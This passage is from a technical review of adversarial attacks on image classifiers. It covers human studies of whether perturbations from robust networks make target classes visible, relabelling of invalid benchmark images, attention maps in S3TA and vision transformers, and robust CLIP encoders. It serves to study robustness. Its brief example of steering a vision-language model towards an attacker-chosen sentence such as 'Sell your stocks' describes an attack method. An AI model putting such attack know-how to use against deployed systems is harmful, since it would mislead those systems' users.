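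At a budget of 30, targeted attacks on the network trained at 3 made people choose the target about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Attacks on the ordinary network had no targeted effect. A control that blended each photograph with a real picture of the target class, within the same budget, also had no effect. So a budget of 30 is too small to fade in a dog, but it is enough for an attack using a robust network's gradient to make something that many people call a dog.

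Untargeted attacks on the same robust network had an even larger effect, and about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. An untargeted attack can move towards whichever class is easiest to reach. Gaziv and colleagues interpret the gap between 90% and 60% as a sign that most photographs have several other classes within reach, but not always all eight.

They also measured how visibility changes with the budget, which the earlier demonstrations had not done. People began choosing the target more than 10% of the time at a budget of about 9 for the network trained at a budget of 3, and about 11 for the one trained at 10. An ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 can use a budget of at most 12, and at that budget people probably report the target in only a minority of trials.

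The network trained with a budget of 1 was much less effective. Springer and colleagues found that attacks transferred best to other convolutional networks when the source network had a training budget of about 0.1, so changing what people see evidently takes a more robust source network than fooling another ordinary network does. But three training budgets are too few to find the best one.

People still resisted the attacks better than the robust networks did. The perturbation had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as often as those of a second network with the same kind of training.

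The starting image mattered less than one might expect. People chose the target 55% of the time when the attack began from arbitrary online photographs, and 70% when it began from random noise. But Gaziv and colleagues report that attacks starting from noise often failed to produce convincing pictures of some targets, so the 70% doesn't measure how often people saw a convincing animal. Noise contains no original animal to compete with the target, so even a vague suggestion of a crab may lead people to choose "crab" from the nine answers.

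The short viewing time probably doesn't explain the main result, since varying it between 100 and 800 milliseconds barely changed the effect of untargeted attacks. But even 800 milliseconds is brief, and some images had answers from only two people.

### A slight bias is not recognition

Earlier experiments had found that perturbations from mostly ordinary networks can also influence people, but much less strongly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) attacked ten networks at once, some with an added layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does. Each of their 38 participants saw an image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then flickering random patterns to interrupt further visual processing, and chose between two answers, such as cat and dog.

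A budget of 32/255 is large enough to damage a photograph, so people might make more mistakes without seeing the target. The researchers therefore also tested each perturbation upside down, which preserved its overall strength but destroyed its alignment with the photograph. Accuracy was lower with the upright version for 22 of 35 participants on cats and dogs, 16 of 24 on spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 on broccoli and cabbage.

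In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might have to call an aeroplane a cat or a dog after the attack had pushed the image towards "dog". People chose the target significantly more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. This bias was significant among fast responses but not among slow ones. With no time limit, people generally still recognised the original object.

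In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit and used much smaller perturbations. Their first experiment has the same participant counts as the one by Elsayed and colleagues, so it is probably the same data and not a replication. In three further experiments, each with nearly 400 people, participants compared two altered versions of one photograph. For example, they might see two versions of an omelette photograph, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and have to pick the more cat-like one.

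The same pair of omelette images appeared with both questions, so a participant who always picked the more distorted one would score 50% overall. People chose the predicted version about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance across budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. At 2/255 they chose it 52% of the time. A neural network that played no part in making the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time.

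To compare this with the nine-animal test, suppose that people detect the target on a share *s* of trials and guess evenly among *k* answers on the rest. The share of target answers is then

$$P = s + \frac{1-s}{k}$$

With two answers and *P* = 52%, *s* is 4%. With nine answers and *P* = 60%, it is 55%. People don't guess evenly, so these values of *s* are rough, but the effects behind the 52% and 60% results are clearly very different. The perturbations also differed greatly in size, so not all of the gap comes from the choice of network.

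Even the 4% doesn't require anyone to see a cat, since a slightly more pointed edge could sway a choice between two omelettes. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single images, participants made relatively few errors even at 16/255. Perturbations from ordinary networks evidently contain something that people can use when they have to choose, which fits the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that the apparent noise carries information about the target.

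The kind of network also affected people's judgements. Veerabadran and colleagues compared a convolutional network with one built on self-attention, both about 86% accurate on ImageNet. People who saw an attack from each more often said that the self-attention network's image looked like the target. Its perturbations contained more edges, and people tended to choose the image whose perturbation had stronger edges, but this correlation was weak (0.16).

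### How the answer options affect the result

A forced choice can also make agreement between people and networks look stronger than it is. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, argued that people can anticipate how a network will label even images that look meaningless. In one experiment, participants chose one of 48 labels for each image, and about 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance.

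Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that the average participant agreed with the network on only about 10% of images, compared with 2% expected by chance. None of the 335 participants in the two versions of this experiment agreed with the network on even half of the images. The 90% figure counted everyone who agreed with the network more often than chance, however narrowly.

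Dujmović and colleagues then changed the answer options. One image contained a fluorescent orange curve, which the network labelled "volcano" with over 99% confidence. When the options were "volcano" and three random labels, people could guess from the colour. The new options were lighter, missile, table lamp and volcano, all of which can include a glowing orange shape. Across ten images, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% of the time when they were similar-looking. Chance was 25%.

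These images came from a different procedure, which evolved patterns to fool ordinary networks, so the result doesn't directly undermine the 60% that Gaziv and colleagues found. The options in that study included some fairly similar animals, and for each target class, people mostly chose that class. But choosing "dog" from a list of nine animals is still easier than identifying a dog without a list, and none of these experiments asked people to name the object in their own words.

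### Models between classification and generation

Visible targets may come from features that people also use. The energy-based account suggests that a network learns such features when it is trained to model images as well as classify them. In May 2026, Chang Ortega and colleagues tested this with eleven settings of JEM, the joint energy-based model, for each training domain. They kept the architecture and data fixed and varied a weight α from 0, which trains only the classifier, to 1, which trains only the model of images.

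When the models were compared with existing human data on six tasks, the best match always came from a mixture. The best α was 0.5 for judging how glossy a surface looks, 0.8 for matching how people divide their answers on ambiguous CIFAR-10 images, and 0.3 for matching attribution heat maps to the regions people click on as useful for recognising an object.

A model at α = 1 never learns to classify, so it was unlikely to win on tasks that compare its labels with people's. It is more informative that pure classification also lost on every task, including the similarity and gloss tasks, which don't depend on labels.

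One experiment resembles the attacks. The researchers took images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and moved them along the energy gradient with a little noise. Models with α of at least 0.3 were then more likely to label the images by shape. People rely mostly on shape in such images, so a gradient that strengthens shape might also draw targets that people recognise. But the researchers had models classify the changed images and didn't ask people what they saw. The study supports the idea that modelling images makes a classifier's features more human-like, but it didn't test whether attacks on such a classifier produce clearer targets.

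### When the original label no longer fits

Visible targets cause a problem for measuring robustness. Suppose an attack changes a photograph of a cat within the permitted budget, and both the model and people who see the result classify it as a dog. A standard benchmark keeps the label "cat" and counts the model's output as an error, even though it matches human judgement. Counting it as an error requires a reason to label the image by what it originally showed rather than what it shows now.

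Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to find out how often this happens. They trained a CIFAR-10 model that was 93.68% accurate on clean images and 73.71% accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255, a record at the time. Three members of their research group then labelled the attacked and clean versions of all 2,629 images on which the attack had succeeded, marking their confidence as high or low. GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions as a fourth rater.

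The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 28% of the successful attacks and 7.3% of the test set. They classed 39% of the invalid images as deceptive, meaning most raters made the same wrong choice as the model. The rest were ambiguous, with no clear object.

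The robust accuracy of the same model depends on how one scores these images:

| Scoring rule | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Count every departure from the original label as an error | 73.7% |
| Count the model's answer as correct on deceptive images | about 76.5% |
| Remove all invalid images | 79.5% |

Bartoldson and colleagues propose the last rule. The middle figure is derived from their counts and comes closest to measuring whether the model agrees with people, since it counts the model as correct only where most raters chose the model's label. Under either rule, the usual benchmark understates how well the model does by human standards.

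The human answers also suggest an upper limit on model accuracy. If people labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. A model that relied on exactly the same visible content as people could then score no higher on the original labels. Measured against that limit, the best model's shortfall would be about 17 percentage points instead of 26.

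Bartoldson and colleagues separately found a similar limit by fitting curves to more than 200 training runs. The curves relate the loss under attack to model size and to the amount and quality of training data. The curve they used for their main prediction levels off near 90% accuracy with unlimited perfect data. The close match with the human figure may be partly luck, because another of their curves has a higher minimum loss, equivalent to about 87% accuracy under their own conversion.

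The human ceiling is also unreliable. The raters' accuracy on the 2,629 images was about 64% after the attack, and the reported drop of 25% implies that they mislabelled between 11% and 15% of the clean versions. Perhaps a third of their errors would have happened without the attack. All three raters belonged to the team running the study, and CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels across, so a head may occupy just a few pixels. Results from Gaziv and colleagues suggest that larger photographs can also become invalid, but mostly with larger perturbations. How often this happens on ImageNet at 4/255 is unknown.

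Invalid images can affect training too. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looks like a cross between a horse and a dog after a ten-step attack of the kind they use in adversarial training. Training on such an image with the label "horse" teaches the model to ignore features that people would use to recognize a dog.

### Should the benchmark keep its labels?

Elsayed and colleagues make a good case for keeping the original labels. They argue that an adversarial example is an input designed to cause a mistake, and that a mistake is not the same as a departure from human judgement. If it were, nobody could fool a person, because whatever the person saw would be correct by definition. They score answers against the label that people gave the clean image, assuming that a small perturbation doesn't change the true class.

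This matches how people would use many classifiers. If a wildlife camera photographs a cat and an attacker alters the photograph to look like a dog, it is still a record of a cat. If the system labels it "dog", the attacker has succeeded, even if a ranger would make the same mistake. The defence fails only where the label is supposed to describe the picture itself, which is arguably the case on CIFAR-10.

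Fixed labels also make scores easier to compare. The attack produces different images for each model, so a benchmark based on human judgement would need new raters every time. Bartoldson and colleagues needed 5,258 answers from each person to examine one model. Reusing their list of invalid images wouldn't solve this, because an attack on another model might turn the same cat into something else or leave it recognisable.

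Removing invalid images only from the model's failures also biases the score upwards. Suppose the attack makes a cat look like a dog, but the model still labels it "cat". This is an error by the human standard, but it would count as a success in the revised score. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed, without checking, that people would agree with all 7,371 of the model's correct answers. A flexible standard also makes it tempting to excuse failures afterwards, as Fort did with the house that became a road. Zoran and colleagues faced a similar question with their attacked photographs.

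Fixed labels are better for comparing models, as long as nobody assumes a perfect observer would score 100%. Attacks on ordinary networks rarely change what people see, so nearly all of the resulting errors are real. But as models become more robust, more of the successful attacks make the target visible to people, and the benchmark increasingly marks the best models wrong for answers that people would give too.

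## Attention maps of image classifiers before and after an attack

Most of the classifiers discussed so far have no attention component, so researchers must estimate afterwards which regions affected an answer. S3TA, the classifier that Zoran and colleagues attacked to make a beaver's head appear in a photograph of a wallet, computes attention weights as it classifies an image. Comparing these weights on clean and attacked photographs could help show whether an attack works by changing the object or by drawing attention elsewhere.

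### How S3TA works

The name stands for soft, sequential, spatial, top-down attention. A modified ResNet-152 first turns the photograph into a grid of 28 by 28 cells, with 2,048 numbers per cell. A standard ResNet would end with a 7 by 7 grid, which is too coarse to show much about where the model attends. The first 32 numbers in each cell are its key and the other 2,016 are its value. The model adds 64 fixed numbers to both to encode the cell's position, which the later steps would otherwise lose.

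A recurrent network called an LSTM, which carries a memory from one step to the next, controls the rest. Each step goes like this:

1. A small network turns the LSTM's memory and its latest class scores into four queries. Each query belongs to one of four "attention heads".
2. The model matches each query with the keys of all 784 cells, which gives one attention map per head.
3. The weighted sum of the values gives one list of numbers per head, called the answer.
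4. The LSTM takes in the four answers and updates its memory.

After the last step, another small network turns the memory into scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The ResNet runs only once per photograph, so the keys and values stay the same while the queries change from step to step. The first four queries are the same for every photograph, because the LSTM has not yet received any information about the image. An attack can therefore change the first four maps only through the keys.

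Zoran and colleagues adversarially trained versions with 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, using random target classes and a budget of 16/255.

### How much robustness attention adds

The table shows how these models performed on ImageNet after 1,000 steps of targeted PGD at 16/255. "Training steps" is the number of PGD steps used to attack each image during training. The denoising network, which held the previous record, has extra layers that filter noise out of its internal features.

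| Model | Training steps | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 10 | 70.66% | 29.5% | 55.84% |
| S3TA, 2 looks | 10 | 72.30% | 33.97% | 50.40% |
| S3TA, 4 looks | 10 | 72.48% | 37.99% | 47.50% |
| S3TA, 8 looks | 10 | 72.14% | 38.48% | 47.09% |
| S3TA, 16 looks | 10 | 72.54% | 38.70% | 48.16% |
| ResNet-152 | 30 | 63.62% | 36.18% | 41.37% |
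| Denoising network | 30 | 66.02% | 43.39% | 32.54% |
| S3TA, 16 looks | 30 | 64.55% | 46.11% | 24.91% |

With the same amount of adversarial training, S3TA with 16 looks is 9 to 10 percentage points more accurate under attack than the ResNet. Zoran and colleagues describe a "computational race" in which the defender can counter a longer attack by using more looks. Their figures give this limited support, because four looks already provide most of the gain. Going from four to sixteen adds 0.7 points of accuracy, and the attack reaches its target slightly more often with sixteen.

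They also call the 16-look S3TA model with 10-step training more robust than the ResNet with 30-step training. S3TA is more accurate under attack (38.7% against 36.2%), but the attack also reaches its target on more images (48% against 41%). S3TA's higher accuracy on clean images may account for some of its lead in accuracy under attack.

The S3TA accuracies are upper limits, because a stronger attack could lower them. Zoran and colleagues note that PGD may not be the best attack on a sequential model. When they replaced the fixed-size steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel value, 250 steps reduced the best S3TA model's accuracy to 36.8%, compared with 46.7% under ordinary PGD. The same change lowered the ResNet's accuracy from 37.6% to 26.4%, so the gap remained. Starting the 1,000-step attack from 100 random points instead of one lowered S3TA's accuracy by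 only about one point.

It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from attention itself, because S3TA also has a finer grid and a recurrent controller. Zoran and colleagues don't report results for a ResNet with the finer grid but no attention.

### What appears in the attacked images

The wallet attack used the 8-look S3TA model. After 250 steps of PGD towards "beaver", both S3TA and an adversarially trained ResNet-152 gave that label. The image made to attack S3TA contains a coherent beaver's head, while the one made to attack the ResNet shows nothing recognisable.

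Zoran and colleagues compared attacks of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps on the 4-look model. An electric locomotive with visible depth appeared in a photograph of a volcano, and a king snake appeared on the ground beside a wooden fence. In two photographs of gazelles, attacks produced a camel's head on the bark of a tree and a beagle accompanied by a man. The man was not part of the target, but he may be part of what the model associates with beagles.

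Attacks on the ResNet also changed these photographs visibly. The changes were mostly local and at best produced a few disconnected features of the target class. The published results for the two models therefore differ mainly in how coherent the target looks, since both models are robust enough for some of it to show.

A network does not need attention to produce a recognisable target, even with perturbations of this size. A perturbation at 16/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 24. Gaziv and colleagues used robust ResNet-50s without attention and found that people began to report the target at an ℓ2 length of about 9. They trained their networks with an ℓ2 budget, which might partly explain why their images were clearer than those from this ResNet-152.

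Zoran and colleagues report that many attacks on S3TA produced no visible structure, even after 10,000 steps. In one of their printed examples, with "washbasin" as the label, a patch of what might be tiles appeared, but no washbasin. They found that coherent structures appeared mostly where the photograph already contained something the attack could build on. They do not report how many attacks they inspected or what share showed the target.

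Visible targets were much more common midway through training, when the model was already a good classifier but had not reached its peak robustness. Examples from this stage include the head of an iguana and the body of a cobra. In another example, the attack drew a water ouzel along with water, which often appears beside this bird in photographs.

Zoran and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prevent such structures as part of its defence. This would fit the measurements by Srinivas and colleagues, in which gradients were most recognisable at moderate robustness. A simpler explanation may be that attacks on less robust models succeed more often, so more of the images show the target. By the end of 30-step training, the attack reached its target on only a quarter of images.

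The training schedule also complicates the comparison. The 16-look model used four looks for the first 35 passes through the data, eight for the next 35, and sixteen after that. The appendix text indicates that the midway examples came from this model, although the caption names the 4-look model. If the text is right, the midway network was using half as many looks as the finished one.

### Losing attention without changing the object

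Softmax weights sum to one, so an attack can take attention away from an object while leaving the object exactly as it was. Suppose a map has four locations, with the object at A:

| Location | Score before | Weight before | Score after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (object) | 2 | 61% | 2 | 24% |
| B | 1 | 22% | 1 | 9% |
| C | 0 | 8% | 3 | 64% |
| D | 0 | 8% | 0 | 3% |

The attack changed only the score at C, yet the object's weight fell by more than half. The object's value is unchanged, but it makes up a much smaller part of what the LSTM receives.

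S3TA has 784 cells, so one cell would rarely matter this much. If an object covers 100 cells with a score of 2 and every other cell scores 0, the object gets 52% of the attention. Raising a background patch of 5 by 5 cells to a score of 4 gives the patch 49% and leaves the object with 27%. The patch covers 40 by 40 pixels, about 3% of the image.

An attack can also change what the model reads at a location without changing the location's weight. For one head, with weights $a_i$, values $v_i$ and scores $s_i$, the answer and its sensitivity to a score are

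$$A = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad \frac{\partial A}{\partial s_i} = a_i\,(v_i - A)$$

Raising a location's score has a large effect if the location already has some weight $a_i$ and its value differs from the current answer. The effect of changing the value directly is also proportional to $a_i$. A location with almost no weight therefore contributes very little to the attacker's gradient through either its score or its value.

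PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient, so it still moves pixels there by full steps. But each pixel affects many cells, and cells with more weight have more influence on the direction the pixel moves. This may be one reason the visible structures tended to grow from existing features. Branches that already match a query slightly get some weight, so the attack can strengthen that match.

### The bloodhound in the branches

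The attack that drew some of the 16-look model's attention to dog-like branches used a photograph of an indigo bunting, a small blue bird. The figure shows where the four heads attend at each of the sixteen steps, and some heads stay on the bird. Zoran and colleagues admit that the branches' resemblance to a bloodhound is not very noticeable to people.

Zoran and colleagues conclude that the faint dog was enough to draw attention away and cause the wrong label. The maps are consistent with this, but they come from a single photograph, and the figure appears to include maps only for the attacked version. Some heads might attend to the background of any bird photograph, in which case they would have attended to the branches without the attack. Zoran and colleagues also say that attacks "often" draw attention away from the main object, but they give no count.

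The clearest pictures and the maps also come from different models. The beaver comes from the 8-look model, the locomotive from the 4-look model and the bloodhound from the 16-look model. No example has both an obvious target and maps showing that attention moved to it.

Even a correct map leaves some doubt about which pixels mattered, because the underlying ResNet is deep enough for each cell's key and value to depend on pixels far outside the cell. A head whose attention moves to the branches might be responding partly to changes elsewhere in the photograph.

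### Why the structures might be coherent

Zoran and colleagues offer two hypotheses. One is that attention pools information from large parts of the image, so the gradient spreads quickly across all of it. The other is that repeated looks let the model attend to more places, so the gradient can reach those places too.

Pooling over a large area can't fully explain the coherence, because the ResNet does it too. Its last step averages the features over the entire grid, and the gradient of an average reaches every cell equally. But the two models combine the cells differently. In the ResNet, an ear in one corner and an eye in another can raise the score for "dog" as much as an ear and an eye side by side. S3TA reads all the features through one map at a time, and each value comes with its position, so the controller could learn that an ear and an eye belong together. Zoran and colleagues make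 a similar point when they describe the model's design, and this difference seems to explain the coherence better than the size of the pooled area does.

If the repeated-looks hypothesis is right, coherent structures should be rarer in the 2-look model than in the 16-look one, although the researchers' locomotive needed only four looks. This prediction would be easy to test, but the researchers, who trained both models, did not publish the comparison.

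### Heat maps of ordinary networks under attack

Other researchers have used attribution heat maps to study shifts of this kind in networks without attention. The largest count here comes from *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Activation Rectification and Preservation* (2022). Wu, Sang and colleagues attacked the 38,245 ImageNet validation photographs that an ordinary Inception-v3 classified correctly, changing each with a single step towards the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability. After the attack, the network misclassified 74.1% of the photographs.

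Wu and colleagues computed a Grad-CAM map on an 8-by-8 grid before and after each attack. They kept the highest-scoring cells in each map and measured overlap as the number of cells in both sets divided by the number in either. An overlap of 1 means the sets are identical.

| Cells kept | Overlap, attack failed | Overlap, attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.574 | 0.393 |
| 10 | 0.677 | 0.490 |
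| 20 | 0.766 | 0.609 |
| 30 | 0.807 | 0.676 |

With five cells kept in each map, an overlap of 0.393 means that the two maps share about three cells. For failed attacks, they share closer to four. The maps moved even when the attack failed. They moved more when it succeeded, but even then they usually stayed in much the same area.

LIME hides parts of an image and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. With its eight most important regions, the overlap was again lower for successful attacks (0.138) than for failed ones (0.212). Both figures are far lower than with Grad-CAM, so how far "attention" appears to move evidently depends a lot on the method.

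The maps from before the attack also predicted, to some extent, whether it would succeed. The attack succeeded on 82.8% of the 5,857 photographs where the map overlapped poorly with the box around the object. Wu and colleagues suggest that a network that relies on the background is easier to fool.

All these comparisons depend on which class each map is computed for. If the clean image's map is for "trash can" and the attacked image's map is for "coffee pot", the maps may differ even if the network's internal features have hardly changed. An introductory example in the paper uses the correct label for both maps, but the definition used for the counts doesn't specify the class.

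Kotyan and Vargas (2021), in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, show that an attack's effect on a Grad-CAM map depends on which class the map is made for. They attacked a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and made separate maps for the correct class and the wrong class it then predicted. After PGD, the map for the correct class was badly distorted, but the map for the predicted class covered nearly the same region as the original map. For a ship misclassified as a cat, this means the network still used the region with the ship, but as evidence for a cat.

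By contrast, when attacks changed only a few pixels by a large amount, the map for the wrong class moved towards the altered pixels or away from them, and the map for the correct class barely changed. Kotyan and Vargas show only a handful of images, and a CIFAR-10 object often fills most of the frame, which leaves attention little room to move. Still, their examples show that an attack can succeed without shifting the network's attention to another part of the picture.

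In *Adversarial Robustness via Attention Transfer*, Li, Feng and colleagues found that attacks shifted or shrank the attention maps of three ordinary networks (VGG16, DenseNet and ResNet50). In two photographs attacked at 16/255, the shift grew over 2, 8 and 16 rounds of PGD. The map shifted a lot for a lorikeet that was misclassified as a "black swan", but only a little for a mastiff that kept its label. Li and colleagues take this to suggest a causal link between the shift and the error, although a stronger attack could increase both without one causing the other.

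They also built a defence on the idea by adding a penalty to adversarial training for any difference between the defended network's map and an ordinary network's map on the clean photograph. They report 63.81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under 20-step PGD, compared with 51.59% for the best earlier method.

Making the network robust by keeping the maps in place would be better evidence than a correlation. However, the same defence also pushes the class scores for clean and attacked images together, as did adversarial logit pairing, which longer attacks later broke. The defence's accuracy fell from 70.15% after seven attack steps to 63.81% after twenty, and may fall further with more steps.

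Maps for the target class can also show which existing parts of an image an attack uses. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018) introduced an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values. After targeted attacks on an ordinary Inception-v3, the heat maps covered completely different regions depending on the target. When the target was "missile", the map covered only a tower in the photograph for every attack method tested. A tower already looks somewhat like a missile, much as the branches may have resembled a dog. But people could barely tell the shifted-pixel version from the original, so this ordinary network produced the map without a visible missile in the image.

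### What robust classifiers respond to on clean images

A target's visibility depends partly on location, but the model also has to respond to patterns that people can see. In *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of AlexNet and ResNet-50 on clean ImageNet photographs. The adversarial training used a small perturbation budget of about 1.3/255.

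Guided backpropagation traces the class score back to the pixels and discards negative gradients along the way. It showed that the ordinary ResNet and the robust one both responded to the main object. The ordinary ResNet also responded to fine texture, such as the veins of an insect's wing or a dog's hair, while the robust one responded mainly to strong edges. Images optimised to activate the robust network's deeper layers also contained larger structures.

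Since such maps can mislead, Itazuri and colleagues measured the networks' accuracy on altered photographs. A median filter removes fine detail but keeps strong edges, and after repeated filtering the robust networks became more accurate than the ordinary ones. With Gaussian blur, which softens all edges, the ordinary networks remained more accurate. This is good evidence that the robust networks rely more on strong edges and outlines than the ordinary ones do.

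They also replaced the texture of objects while keeping their shapes. The ordinary ResNet-50 labelled 6.9% of these images correctly and the robust one 11.1%, so even the robust network hardly recognises objects by shape the way people do. Reversing the colours lowered the robust network's accuracy from 71.5% to 23.3%, a larger drop than the ordinary network's, which went from 75.8% to 32.4%.

These tests help explain the pictures without assuming any shift in attention. An attack on a network that ignores fine texture has to alter edges and larger shapes to change the network's answer, and people can see those changes. The tests used networks with no attention component and photographs that had not been attacked.

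### Vision transformers

S3TA never became a standard design, and the most common attention-based classifier is the vision transformer. It cuts a photograph into patches, often of 16 by 16 pixels, and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, each token produces its own queries and gathers information from the others, whereas in S3TA the queries come from a controller with a memory of earlier looks. An extra class token collects the information the model uses to classify the image, and its attention weights over the patches form the map that researchers usually show.

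Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, compared attention maps in an ordinary DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, and one adversarially trained at 4/255. In the ordinary model, the six heads of the last layer had sparse and similar maps. In the robust model, the maps concentrated on the object, and different heads covered different parts of it. For another transformer, Croce and Hein mapped the size of the keys instead of the attention weights. The ordinary version had strong responses at random positions, but the robust version did not. The robust version's heads also picked out similar features in three photographs of dogs.

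These are examples on clean images, without counts. Croce and Hein also made a map by attacking the photograph directly. They placed a 16 by 16 patch at each of 196 positions in turn, optimised its pixels for 100 steps to push the model away from the correct label, and recorded how high the loss went.

In robust models, but not in ordinary ones, the most damaging positions lay on features specific to the class. This map records the effect of changing the image, so it is easier to interpret than attention weights. It also suggests that, for these robust models, altering the object usually does more damage than adding a distraction elsewhere. However, the attack had no target and concentrated its changes in one small square, so this result doesn't rule out the kind of distraction seen with the bloodhound.

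Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, compared attention in DeiT-S, an ordinary transformer, before and after attacks that try to change the label with as little distortion as possible. They combined the attention weights from all layers into one map per image. The maps before and after the attacks had correlations between 0.873 and 0.918, where 1 means a perfect match. Attention hardly moved, so these attacks probably don't work by shifting the model's attention. The perturbations were much smaller than those that made targets visible in S3TA.

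*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) provides theoretical support for the same conclusion. It analyses a simplified transformer whose input patches contain either a signal about the class or noise. After enough adversarial training, perturbations that are small compared with the signal can change the attention weights by only a limited proportion. With moderate perturbations, attention stays close to the uniform weights it had at the start of training. The proof covers this simplified model, so the result may not apply to a large network trained on photographs.

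The spread of attention may matter as well as its location. *PatchGuard* (2025) studied vision transformers that locate defects in images. PGD did less damage where each patch attended to more of the others, and attention was wider in the adversarially trained model than in the ordinary one. The paper argues that concentrated attention is easier to attack because a smaller perturbation can disrupt it. This gives some support to the idea that pooling over a large area helps robustness, but the paper doesn't address whether the area affects what people see.

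### Later work on the S3TA result

A brief search found no study that repeats the S3TA analysis with counts. The "adversarial" images in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) contain blur and similar corruptions. They were not optimised towards a target, so there is no target to look for in them.

In a proper repetition, researchers would attack many photographs on an adversarially trained classifier with attention, and compare each model's maps on the clean and attacked versions. They would also ask people whether they could see the target and where. Doing this with S3TA itself would take a lot of computing, since training one model took 42 to 70 hours on 128 of Google's specialised processor cores.

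A tentative observation has started to circulate as an established finding. The survey *Visual Attention Methods in Deep Learning* (2022) criticises S3TA as inefficient, but states that its evaluation showed attention to be crucial for robustness because perturbations draw attention away from the object. S3TA does have better robustness figures than the ResNet, but the only published evidence for this shift in attention is the examples of the bunting and the branches.

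## Vision-language models: visible objects, visible words and heat maps

With a classifier, an attacker has to choose the target from a fixed list of labels. With a vision-language model, the target can be any text, including a sentence such as "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing." It is less obvious how an image would show that sentence than how it would show a beaver. One possibility is that the image would contain the sentence as written text.

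### How CLIP scores an image against a text

CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder φ turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the text encoder ψ turns a text into a list of the same length. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

$$s(x,t) = \cos(\phi(x),\, \psi(t))$$

CLIP trains on images from the web and their captions. Training raises the score of each image with its own caption and lowers its score with other captions. To use CLIP as a classifier, a user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the class whose text scores highest for the image.

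Small differences in score can change the probabilities a lot, because CLIP divides the scores by a small number τ before applying softmax. If τ is 0.01 and a picture scores 0.30 for "cat" and 0.25 for "dog", the probability of "cat" is 99.3%. An attack that lowers the "cat" score by 0.03 and raises the "dog" score by 0.03 changes the answer to "dog".

A targeted attack on CLIP raises *s* for a text the attacker chose. It doesn't have to lower *s* for any other text, so this is closer to raising a logit than to raising a probability.

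The cheapest way to make CLIP robust is to take a finished image encoder and train it a little longer on attacked ImageNet photographs. Two such methods come up repeatedly below. TeCoA uses the ImageNet class names and trains the encoder to keep matching attacked photographs to the right name. FARE uses no labels. It finds the perturbation that moves the features furthest from those the original encoder gave the clean photograph, and trains the new encoder to make this distance small:

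$$\min_{\phi}\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x) - \phi(x+\delta)\|_2^2$$

Because its features stay close to the original ones, a FARE encoder can replace the original in a larger system without retraining the rest.

### Pictures from texts and from stored features

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, used encoders of this kind to generate pictures. They started from a grey image with faint noise and took 500 gradient steps towards a text, with an ℓ2 budget of 100. Spread evenly, that budget lets every pixel value change by about 66 out of 255. Changes this large are easy to see, so this is image synthesis rather than an imperceptible attack.

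With ordinary CLIP the result was mostly noise, while with the robust versions it showed clearly recognisable features of the text, including famous paintings and public figures. The fine-tuning consisted of two passes through ImageNet photographs alone, so CLIP must have learned the paintings in its original training, and fine-tuning made that knowledge accessible through the gradient.

They also generated pictures from stored features. They ran a photograph through the encoder, kept only the 640 numbers it output, and optimised a grey image until its feature vector pointed in the same direction. With the robust encoders, the resulting pictures reproduced the photograph's subject, colours and layout, and even small details such as text. Different starting noise produced slightly shifted or mirrored versions of the scene. These pictures looked more realistic than the ones made from text,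 perhaps because CLIP's image and text features occupy somewhat separate regions of their shared space.

To avoid judging the pictures only by eye, Croce and colleagues reconstructed 100 photographs with each encoder and used several encoders to measure how similar each reconstruction was to the original. DINO is an image encoder trained without text.

| Encoder that made the picture | Score from CLIP | Score from robust CLIP (FARE) | Score from DINO | Score from robust DINO |
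|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Robust CLIP (FARE) | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Robust CLIP (TeCoA) | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.65 |

The noise made using ordinary CLIP matches the photograph almost perfectly by CLIP's own similarity score, but hardly at all by DINO's. The images made using the robust encoders have moderate DINO scores, even though DINO was not used to make them. This is decent evidence that these images contain something other networks also use, though DINO is no substitute for human observers.

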